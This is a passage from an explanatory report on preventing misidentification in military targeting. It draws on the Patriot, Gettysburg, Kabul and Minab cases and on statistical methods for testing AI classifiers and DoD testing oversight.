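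A crew can read such a display in seconds, so it suits air defence. But a list of evidence can mislead them if it omits the condition of the equipment. "No IFF reply" on the Gettysburg's screens would have looked like good evidence that the Super Hornets were hostile, unless the screens had also shown that the IFF was faulty.

### A second source that can disagree

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a building is a weapons store, and an informant reports that it is. If informants make this report nine times as often about real stores as about other buildings, the chance rises to 50 per cent. A second, equally reliable report from an independent informant raises it to 90 per cent. But if the second informant is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

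Reviewers have to trace each report to its origin before they count it. Two databases may agree because an analyst copied an entry from one to the other, and a commander who sees both may think two agencies have confirmed the target.

Crews can also create new evidence. Hutchins and colleagues divide the evidence about an aircraft into what the sensors measure and how the pilot responds to the crew's actions, such as a warning, a change of course or illumination by radar. If the pilot turns away after a warning, the crew learns something it could not have learned by watching alone. This takes from seconds to a few minutes. It works only if the pilot can receive the message, which flight 655's pilots mostly could not.

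For a strike on a ground target, the second source might be another camera angle, an informant or a public business listing. Finding a reliable informant may take days, but an internet search takes minutes and would have found the school in Minab.

The support for checking a second source comes mostly from inquiries into particular mistakes. The RAF board thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had had the wider air picture from headquarters. That is a reasonable judgement about one incident, but it doesn't show how many errors a second source would prevent in general.

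### Repairs after the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns

The Defense Science Board task force that reviewed the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 called for more operator involvement and control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Army to fix the IFF problems and share the air picture better. Better communications could have helped to identify the Tornado. Tighter control of automatic firing could have saved Lieutenant White, because the crew that shot him down had not intended to fire.

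Giving an operator the final decision helps only if the operator can tell when the system is wrong. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Better training takes weeks before a war, but it adds no time to an engagement and may save some, because a practised crew knows what to check first.

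Public accounts describe these recommendations in much more detail than their results. Even a long period without another friendly shootdown would be weak evidence that they worked. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties in 2003, or one in 20,500. At that rate, there is about a 37 per cent chance that another 20,500 sorties would pass without a friendly shootdown. It would take roughly 61,000 sorties in similar conditions without one to be fairly confident that the rate had fallen.

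After the Gettysburg inquiry, the Navy began 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation. Officers told The War Zone that it had also invested more than $55 million since the shootdown in correcting problems with the Aegis weapon system. One senior officer blamed the attack partly on a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake.

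Software repairs make friendly jets more likely to appear as friendly, and joint training makes crews more likely to know when the jets will return. But a cruiser that is training with its carrier can't escort ships elsewhere. The inquiry supports both changes, but the Navy has published no count of misidentifications before and after them, so their effect is unknown.

### Someone assigned to disagree

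A red team is a person or group whose job is to argue against a plan or conclusion. In his inquiry into the 2021 Kabul strike, General Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias in strike teams, including the use of a red team. The support for this practice in targeting is that recommendation, and no public trial has compared strike teams that have a red team with teams that don't.

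A useful challenger in Kabul would have asked how often harmless drivers do what Ahmadi did. The analysts saw men load heavy containers and knew that bombers do this. To judge how strongly it suggested a bomb, they also needed to know how many ordinary people carry water in a city where the supply fails. A red team can provide that number, or at least point out that nobody has it. The challenger could also have predicted what an aid worker would do next and checked the video for it. Either check might take half an hour, and the Americans watched the car for about eight hours.

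*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports experiments outside the military that compared sincere dissent in groups with dissent from a member who was only playing the part. Sincere dissent stimulated better thinking, which is a reason for caution about assigning someone to object. People may discount objections from someone who has to object, and a challenger who loses every argument may stop trying.

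A red team probably needs its own access to evidence and the authority to delay a strike. If it sees only the file that everyone else has already accepted, it may find nothing wrong, as happened with the reviewers of the Minab target. Authority matters too. On the Gettysburg, sailors with doubts faced a captain who was about to fire.

### Rechecking the age and origin of a record

Many targets for planned strikes come from lists that analysts have kept for years, so reviewers should first check when somebody last confirmed the label and on what evidence. In the earlier invented example, 1 in 500 military sites passes into civilian use each year, so an unchecked list of 1,000 sites contains about 20 wrong labels after ten years. If analysts rechecked every site once a year and caught every change, an average of only one label would be wrong. If each check caught only half of the outstanding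 changes, the average would be about three.

At two hours per site, the annual check would take 2,000 hours, or about one analyst's working year. Real lists are longer and some sites are harder to judge, but the effort is small compared with that of an air campaign. Analysts can also do most of this work in peacetime, when the results aren't urgent.

The choice of images matters as much as the date of the check. At Minab, software that compared the planners' images, reportedly from about 2019, with new ones might have found no change to the school's wall, because the wall appeared in both. The comparison has to start with an image from when the label was last known to be correct, and reviewers can request that image only if they know how old the label is.

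After the Minab strike, Palantir built additional tools to recheck the original intelligence for inconsistencies and gaps that human reviewers had missed, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, confirmed in October 2026 that it had built AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own". Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* adds that he called Bloomberg's reporting wrong and said human error was the likely cause of the strike.

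Palantir's tools address the failure that led to the attack, but the public evidence for them is a supplier's description. A test would run them on a list that includes labels known to be outdated, then count how many of those they flag and how many correct labels they flag by mistake. The result would depend heavily on whether the tools check separate sources, such as business listings, or only the database itself.

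Sankar also said that one person can now do in four hours what took 50 people two weeks. With 40-hour weeks, that reduces 4,000 hours of work to 4. If the claim is true, an army could use one per cent of the saved time, about 40 hours, for checks. But if it uses all the saved time to work faster, or removes the other 49 people, fewer people will have a chance to notice details such as a playground.

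This kind of check is still necessary with faster software. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. When an officer approves a target without knowing how old its label is, the approval adds very little evidence that the target was correctly identified.

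### Alerts about civilians and lost vehicles

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, started from how armies harm civilians and then looked for places where software might help. They work for CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed several thousand incidents of civilian harm. They propose four functions to develop first:

- an alert when software detects additional people around the target
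- a comparison of recent images with those used to estimate civilian casualties, to pick out changes such as extra cars beside a building
- a warning that the vehicle under observation is no longer the one that observers were following before
- recognition of protective emblems such as the red cross

The first function is meant to help operators who concentrate on the target and miss a person walking into view. In Kabul, a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. Suppose operators overlook 60 per cent of such arrivals and the software misses 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.2). They will miss more in the dark or under trees, where their errors coincide, and neither will detect a family inside a house.

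An alert of this kind takes seconds, but on a busy street it would give false alarms almost constantly, and operators would soon ignore it. It is more useful where the casualty estimate assumed that nobody was there.

The alert also doesn't correct a mistaken identification. It might have saved the children in Kabul by delaying the missile, but Ahmadi would still have been a suspected bomber. Lewis and Ilachinski make a similar point about precision weapons, which don't protect civilians whom an attacker has mistaken for a military target.

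The warning about a swapped vehicle does address misidentification. Suppose observers have a 2 per cent chance of following the wrong car each time the right one passes behind a building. After 30 such interruptions, they have a 45 per cent chance of having made at least one swap (1 − 0.98³⁰). Where many cars are the same model and colour, software that compares dents, wheels and roof racks could be valuable if the camera is sharp enough to show them.

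Lewis and Ilachinski report that field experiments by the Australian armed forces showed that recognising emblems is useful. They don't want an emblem to block an attack automatically, because a site can lose its protection and fighters can misuse the symbol. The other three functions are proposals. Lewis and Ilachinski also applied their ideas to the Kabul strike and concluded that AI might have helped avert the harm, but they already knew what had gone wrong. A fair test would include many ordinary strikes, so that researchers could also count unnecessary alerts.

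Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a related tool, Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a set distance of a target. It always searches the military's global No Strike List of protected sites. Users choose the distance, the number of checks and any other data to search, which could include phone locations or recent videos from aid groups. A separate application can scan such material with AI, and the user confirms or rejects what it finds.

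The company demonstrated these tools in June 2025, eight months before Minab, though it is not known whether Central Command used them there. A search of the No Strike List finds a school only if someone has entered it, and the list can be out of date, according to the magazine. Adding a local business directory might have helped more than improving the algorithm.

Lewis and Ilachinski's broadest criticism is that armed forces don't seem to buy systems to protect civilians. Armies bought precision weapons to hit targets more effectively, and any protection for civilians was a by-product. Maven fits this criticism because the military used it in Somalia to find targets. The record of civilian deaths there is therefore weak evidence of what software designed to find civilians could do.

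### The American programme to reduce civilian harm

In 2022 the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which built on work under his three predecessors, including those of the first Trump administration. The plan called for systematic measures against misidentifying targets, better knowledge of where civilians are, and standard ways to investigate harm and learn from it. It also led to specialist staff at military commands and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to develop training and doctrine.

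Such an office can support nearly every practice in the table. Its staff can maintain data on civilian sites, question an identification and compare mistakes across commands. An analyst who works on one strike at a time may never learn that another command has already mistaken water for explosives.

The second Trump administration tried to close the centre, but a defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2025 that Congress would first have to repeal the law requiring it. The Pentagon dismantled much of the wider programme that year anyway, leaving one person on Central Command's team. It is unclear how much work the centre still does, and requiring an office by law does not guarantee that anyone consults it before a strike.

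The cuts came before the Minab strike, which the team did not review. The timing is suggestive, but one case can't show that a full team would have caught the error. The team would have needed to learn about the target in time and to use a source other than the outdated database. It would be hard to compare the programme fairly before and after the cuts, because the Pentagon moved from occasional strikes to a large war soon after them.

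Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that the military has no clear public requirement to slow AI-supported targeting after grave harm to civilians. According to the commentary, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If 1 in 1,000 of those targets had an outdated label, 13 or 14 strikes would have hit the wrong kind of site. An error found on the first day is a reason to check the remaining records for the same fault, and a short pause in strikes on targets from the same database would give analysts time to do it.

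### When delay costs lives

A crew under attack has little time for further checks. A subsonic anti-ship missile flies at roughly 300 metres per second, so a ship that detects one at 25 kilometres has a little over 80 seconds before it hits. The crew cannot convene a red team or trace the source of a report in that time. Testing the IFF equipment, loading the right codes, tightening the criteria and training the crew to read the display all have to happen before the attack. During the attack, the crew can still make checks that take seconds, such as looking at the altitude graph or querying another ship.

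Planners have far more time to check a building on a target list than a moving target. Waiting can still weaken a campaign that depends on surprise, but planners could have checked the label on the school in Minab at any time in the years before the war.

Kabul falls between these cases. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that the identification was wrong, a few more minutes of checking would have caught half of such errors, and a mistaken strike would kill ten people. The check would then save one life on average (0.2 × 0.5 × 10). The airport bombing three days earlier had killed more than 180 people, so the check would be justified only if the delay raised the chance of another such attack by no more than about half a percentage point. A delay might exceed that limit if a car were driving towards the airport gate, but Ahmadi's car was parked in a courtyard with a drone above it, so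 a few more minutes probably carried little risk.

Even troops under fire sometimes have time to wait before striking back. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts how Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot, was protecting an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when gunmen in a town attacked it. He could lawfully have bombed the buildings they were firing from, but he feared for nearby civilians and saw that the fire was having little effect. He and his wingman held back, and 15 minutes later a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived and destroyed the positions. The same delay might have been indefensible if vehicles had been exploding.

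David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, argues that caution can do harm in planned strikes too. He told the magazine that restrictive rules made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. He also said that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days in 2015, but he blamed policies such as requiring complete certainty that an attack on some targets would harm no civilians. An army can require a check of a record's date without requiring that certainty, and the check doesn't take 45 days.

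Deptula also doubts that tools designed for counter-insurgency would suit a war with China, in which the United States might attack thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians. Checking even 1,000 targets for two hours each would keep 28 teams busy around the clock for three days. That is a good reason to check fixed sites before a war and save the remaining time for targets that have moved or changed. A defence official who spoke to the magazine thought that speed would put civilians at much higher risk in such a war, and that Chinese jamming could send some weapons into civilian areas. The Iran campaign also showed that a war against another state's armed forces can involve civilians right next to a base.

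## How can a classifier be tested for reliance on proxies?

Reviewers can allow for a classifier's mistakes only if someone has found out when it makes them. An ordinary accuracy test may not show this, because a proxy that works in the training data usually also works in test data from the same source. The steps below start with checks on paper and end with checks on a system in service. They draw on research into recognisers, Pentagon guidance and ordinary statistics.

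| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the intended inference and its proxies | A proxy that obviously fits harmless objects | A cue that a model learned unnoticed |
| 2. Split data by place and time | Reliance on local or temporary cues | Wrong labels common to all the data |
| 3. Remove or vary one cue at a time | Reliance on that cue | Cues nobody thought of |
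| 4. Show objects absent from the training library | Unknown objects given a known label | Unknown objects unlike those tried |
| 5. Compare stated confidence with accuracy | Overconfidence | Overconfidence in untested conditions |
| 6. Break results down by group and setting | Errors concentrated in a small group | Groups that nobody recorded |
| 7. Simulate missing inputs | Gaps in the data that raise a threat score | Faults that nobody simulated |
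| 8. Test with operators under load | Errors that crews add or fail to catch | The effects of real danger |
| 9. Monitor after fielding | Changes in the population or equipment | Errors that nobody discovers |

### From a written claim to a varied cue

Testers first write down what a label should mean, which measurements stand in for that meaning, and what else could produce the same measurements. The Patriot software that misidentified the Tornado was meant to identify missiles attacking the battery, and its proxies included a descent towards the battery and no IFF reply. The list of alternatives would include a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder landing at a nearby air base, which shows both signs. This step needs no data. Testers also set the pass mark at this stage, so that the results cannot influence it.

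The next step is to divide the examples into training and test sets. A random split puts near-copies of the same scene in both sets, so a model can score well by memorising. Developers can instead split by place, training the model on some regions and testing it on others, or by time, training it on older records and testing it on newer ones. Records about people also need a split by person, or the model may recognise a man's habits from his other records. Shaya used each test set only once, which is sensible because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes gradually fits it to the test.

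A fall in accuracy after such a split shows that something the model relied on has changed, but doesn't identify it. To identify it, testers change one cue while keeping everything else the same. They might take a recorded airliner flight, delete the transponder replies and measure how far the threat score rises. They can then compare that rise with the one the missing replies justify, given how often transponders fail on harmless aircraft. For an image, they can move the vehicle to a different background or mask the vehicle. In unpublished work on satellite images of ships, Shaya finds that location and ship size explain much of what the models learn, so those cues are worth varying too.

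Changing one cue at a time can miss cues that substitute for each other. Suppose a model classifies an aircraft as hostile if either its transponder or its radio is silent. When both are silent, restoring only one doesn't change the classification, and a tester might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testers need to vary some cues together. Shapley values, which Li and colleagues used on radar images, account for this by averaging each cue's effect over every combination of the other cues. This is practical for three image regions but not for fifty separate cues.

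### Unknown objects and stated confidence

No training library contains every vehicle on a road. To test how a model handles missing types, testers can leave some out of training, show them to the finished model and count how often it labels them as a type it was trained on. They should repeat this with different types left out. In Shaya's hardest test, accuracy on the missing vehicles ranged from about 3 to 13 per cent, depending mainly on which ten types were missing. A weapon's test should also include tractors, buses and water tankers, since these may be the most common objects it encounters. If the system can answer "unknown", testers have to check that it gives that answer for unfamiliar objects but not for most familiar ones.

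To check confidence, testers group the labels by the model's confidence and count how many in each group are right. In an invented test of 1,000 labels, the model is 95 per cent confident in 600, of which 93 per cent are right, and 70 per cent confident in the other 400, of which 50 per cent are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 percentage points, most of it from the less confident labels. For the missile recogniser that General Simpson described in 2021, the gap was about 65 points.

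A classifier's confidence may match its accuracy in a test but not in the field, even if the sensor and scenery stay the same, because the proportion of targets may differ. Suppose half the objects in a test are targets, and 90 per cent of the objects that the model labels as targets with 90 per cent confidence really are targets. That score multiplies the odds that an object is a target by nine. If only 1 object in 100 is a target in the field, the same score gives odds of (1 / 99) × 9, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8 per cent. Testers therefore have to report the proportion of targets in their test, and users have to correct the scores for the proportion where they use the model.

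### Groups, settings and missing data

An overall error rate can hide a group that the classifier often gets wrong. Suppose testers show it 2,000 harmless vehicles, of which 1,900 are cars and 100 are water tankers, and it flags 19 cars and 40 tankers as threats. The overall false-positive rate is about 3 per cent, but the rate is 1 per cent for cars and 40 per cent for tankers. The tanker rate matters more in a town that has no running water and relies on tankers.

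Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that looks for temporary command centres. If its training data do not reflect local religious or cultural practices, it may misclassify a peaceful gathering as enemy activity. Testers can look for this error only if they have examples of such gatherings. But Bruun and Bo point out that to make the data more representative, armies must collect more information about local people, which may expand surveillance and infringe on privacy.

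Checking each class separately can also expose a shortcut. In one small network that Li and colleagues studied, the vehicle's own pixels counted against the right answer for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground. The network's overall accuracy, about 96 per cent, did not reveal this.

Testers can easily simulate missing inputs by deleting them from recorded data. Ten inputs that can each be present, missing or out of date have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. About 15 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of states for any two inputs, but testers should also simulate failures that remove several inputs at once, such as the loss of a power supply. If the threat score rises when an input disappears, the designers should have to justify the rise. Such a test on a friendly aircraft coming in to land might have exposed the Patriot's overly broad criteria before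 the war.

### Operators, opponents and service use

The crew and the classifier must be tested together, because separate tests cannot show whether they make the same mistakes. A realistic exercise has several tracks to watch, busy radios and some faulty equipment. It also needs classifier errors for the crew to catch, which can take a long time to collect. If a classifier mislabels 1 object in 100 and a crew handles 200 objects a day, the crew sees about two errors a day, and collecting 100 errors takes about 50 days. Testers can plant more errors, but a crew that sees many of them will become suspicious and probably catch more than it would in service.

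Opponents who learn of a proxy will hide it or imitate it, so a test team should include people who try to mislead the classifier. They can take the list of proxies from the first step and assess how easily an opponent could remove or copy each one. The detailed results may need to be kept secret, but the people who decide where to use the system need to know which labels an opponent can easily make it produce.

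Once a classifier is in use, an army can detect some problems before it knows of any error by comparing new inputs with the training data. If far more people have changed address since a war began than during the training period, the model's scores need to be tested again. Measuring the model's errors requires reviewing its identifications, which works only if someone finds out whether they were correct.

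### Why rare errors are hard to rule out

Suppose a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the probability of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The last column of this table applies each bound to the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties over Iraq in 2003, treating each friendly flight as one trial.

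| Error-free trials | Upper bound on the error rate | False alarms it would allow in 41,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 410 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 41 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 4 |

A classifier that makes no errors in 300 trials could still raise hundreds of false alarms in a large campaign. To support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the error rate, testers need about 30,000 trials with no errors, or about 47,000 with one.

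The trials also have to be independent, and images rarely are. Suppose testers have 30,000 images from 300 flights, 100 from each. If a correlation of ρ links the errors within a flight, the images are worth roughly

30,000 / (1 + 99ρ)

independent trials. With ρ = 0.5, that is about 594, and the bound for an error-free test rises from 0.01 to about 0.5 per cent. If the model is always right or always wrong throughout a flight, the 30,000 images are worth only 300 trials.

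Simulation can supply millions of trials, but they show only how often the classifier fails in the simulated world. If the simulator's designers did not think to include a landing aircraft with a failed transponder, a million trials without an error do not show how the classifier would handle one. Testers can also search deliberately for hard cases. This finds faults much faster than random trials do, but it does not give an error rate, because the cases are not typical.

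Software updates add to the work, because earlier trials tested the old version. By Bloomberg's count, Maven's platform received about one improvement every six days. A computer can test each version on 30,000 stored images in that time. But developers who see the results will gradually fit the model to those images, so testers need a supply of new ones.

If tests can't show that a classifier's false-positive rate is low enough, a commander can still reduce errors by using the weapon where there are fewer harmless objects. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a weapon that searches an area with about 100 civilian vehicles would mistake about one of them for a target per mission. It can't make this error where there are no civilian vehicles, so evidence that the area is free of them then matters more than the classifier's test results.

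### Why intent is harder to test than type

Testers can check a vehicle recogniser's output by reading each vehicle's type from the maker's plate. They cannot check a pilot's intention this way, and staged attack flights do not reveal it either. They can wait to see what a real aircraft does, but if someone attacks it first, they cannot find out what it would have done.

Suppose a system labels 100 aircraft hostile and crews fire at 60 of them. Of the other 40, 2 later attack and 38 fly home. Unless wreckage, recordings or a surviving pilot show whether some of the 60 were hostile, the system's precision could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if none of them were, to 62 per cent, if all of them were. The 5 per cent rate among the 40 can't be assumed for the 60, because crews presumably fired at the aircraft that worried them most.

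Official counts of dead combatants are a poor check on a classifier, because they may rest on the same signs that led to the attack. Labels are more useful if two analysts judge each case separately and record their judgements before they see the classifier's output. If the two disagree about 20 per cent of cases, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10 per cent. Labels with that many errors cannot be used to tell whether a classifier is right 90 or 95 per cent of the time.

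False positives are easier to measure than missed attackers because harmless traffic can often be identified with near certainty. A navy can replay a year of airline flights near its ships and count how many its software labels hostile. Almost every such label would be an error. Because these flights repeat the same routes, they amount to fewer independent trials than the total number of flights, and they don't include friendly jets in combat. The replay would still give a crew much better evidence than a score on simulated attacks.

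The same method is weaker for people. A random sample of phone owners is mostly civilians, but testers can't be sure of each one. Civilians who resemble suspects are rare in such a sample, so testers would need a separate sample of drivers, traders, reporters and aid workers. Someone would also first have to decide whether the category means having links to an armed group or having a continuous combat function.

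### What American rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version of Directive 3000.09 before the revision ordered in 2026, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and consider opponents who adapt. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. The military branch that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require more testing. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review that some weapons need, but the waiver clause does not cover these test requirements.

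The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and has a senior official oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Scharre (2023) notes that tests formerly had to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite test can rule out rare errors. But without a numerical limit, officials can call almost any amount of confidence sufficient.

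An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Read literally, this definition might not cover a building that a commander chose to attack because of a wrong label. So a test for proxies has to compare the label with the facts, even when the commander believed the label.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed procedures. It covers AI-enabled systems in general, so it can apply to decision-support software that the directive leaves out. It requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. The set must include new kinds of example, to show how the model performs under changed conditions. Testers must also use simulation to explore degraded states, make it possible to detect data drift promptly, and evaluate whether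 users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

These requirements cover much of the sequence, particularly unfamiliar examples, operators and monitoring. But the manual does not specifically call for splits by place and time, a test with the target hidden, or a comparison of the classifier's stated confidence with its accuracy. A programme could meet the requirement for new examples with new photographs from a familiar region. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, including language models such as the one in Maven Smart System, until test procedures for them mature.

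The Department of Defense's later *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, the engineering tests that come before trials with ordinary military users. It recommends continuous and adversarial testing, as well as runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors a system as it runs and intervenes if it leaves set limits. Such a monitor can enforce a boundary or a time limit, but it can't correct a wrong label unless it has evidence that the classifier lacks.

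Both publications came after a 2023 study of the US Air Force by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The study committee found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended that it put a senior leader in charge of testing them. The manual supplies part of such a process, but it is weak evidence of what testers do in practice.

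NATO's public commitments are less specific. Its 2021 AI strategy has a reliability principle that closely resembles the Pentagon's and calls for testing and assurance for defined uses throughout a system's life. It refers to NATO or national certification procedures, but does not prescribe a withheld test set or a method for testing operators. The rigor of the tests therefore depends largely on each member state.

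### Tests for protected emblems

Neither the directive's test provisions nor the manual's procedures require a targeting system to recognise the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. Just Security criticised this gap in 2026 and proposed pass/fail tests in which a system must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also called for regional commanders to certify before deployment that a system has passed tests for local aid groups and civilian conditions.

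It is worth testing separately whether a classifier mistakes aid workers for threats. Aid workers often travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of communications equipment and talk to armed groups to arrange safe passage. A classifier that learned these signs from military examples could flag aid workers too. According to Just Security, humanitarian emblems appear to be missing from training sets or treated as background, but this is hard to verify because armed forces rarely publish their training data.

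A useful test is to show the system the same aid convoy with and without its emblem. If the system recommends a strike only when the emblem is missing, the emblem is the convoy's only protection, and darkness, dust or a poor camera angle could hide it. A system that recommends no strike in 300 independent trials with the emblem could still recommend one in up to 1 per cent of such cases.

An emblem test would leave many civilians unprotected. The charity logos on the World Central Kitchen convoy were not among the three protective emblems, and schools like the one in Minab do not normally carry a red cross. Just Security presents emblem recognition as an achievable first step, which seems fair. It also proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose when a targeting algorithm contributed to harming civilians. This would help with a wider range of errors, because outsiders could then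 compare test results with events.

### The office that checks the tests

The military branches run most weapons tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent office in the Pentagon, oversees tests of selected programmes and reports on whether the systems work in realistic conditions. It also wrote the manual and has several duties under the directive.

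On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. In the memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that did not support speed or the efficient use of resources. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he also ended contractor support within seven days and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

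Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), citing the same review, gives the starting figure as 126. Staffing has therefore recovered to between about a third and a half of its former level.

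The office also oversees fewer programmes, 173 in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 the year before. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose, from about 3.0 to 3.8 on GAO's lower count of posts. Some programmes left the list because their tests were complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the drop does not mean that 92 active weapons lost oversight.

Newer systems are a particular concern because many reach the forces through faster purchasing routes. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff told GAO that they had to cover systems outside their background and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Someone without that expertise may not think to test how a classifier performs when jamming removes half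 its inputs. Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

GAO found a higher risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm a case of this happening. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the staff cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The military branches can still test thoroughly on their own, but the team that wants a weapon in service then has more influence over which places, groups and faults its testers try.

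By August 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports from public view, including some that had been online for years, and reading them now requires a Defense Department access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American vulnerabilities from them. That concern is reasonable for a detailed list of what fools a classifier, but the department could withhold those details and still publish the number of trials, the number of test locations and the false positive rate. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who say the public reports help to get critical deficiencies fixed, asked the department to respond by 26 August.
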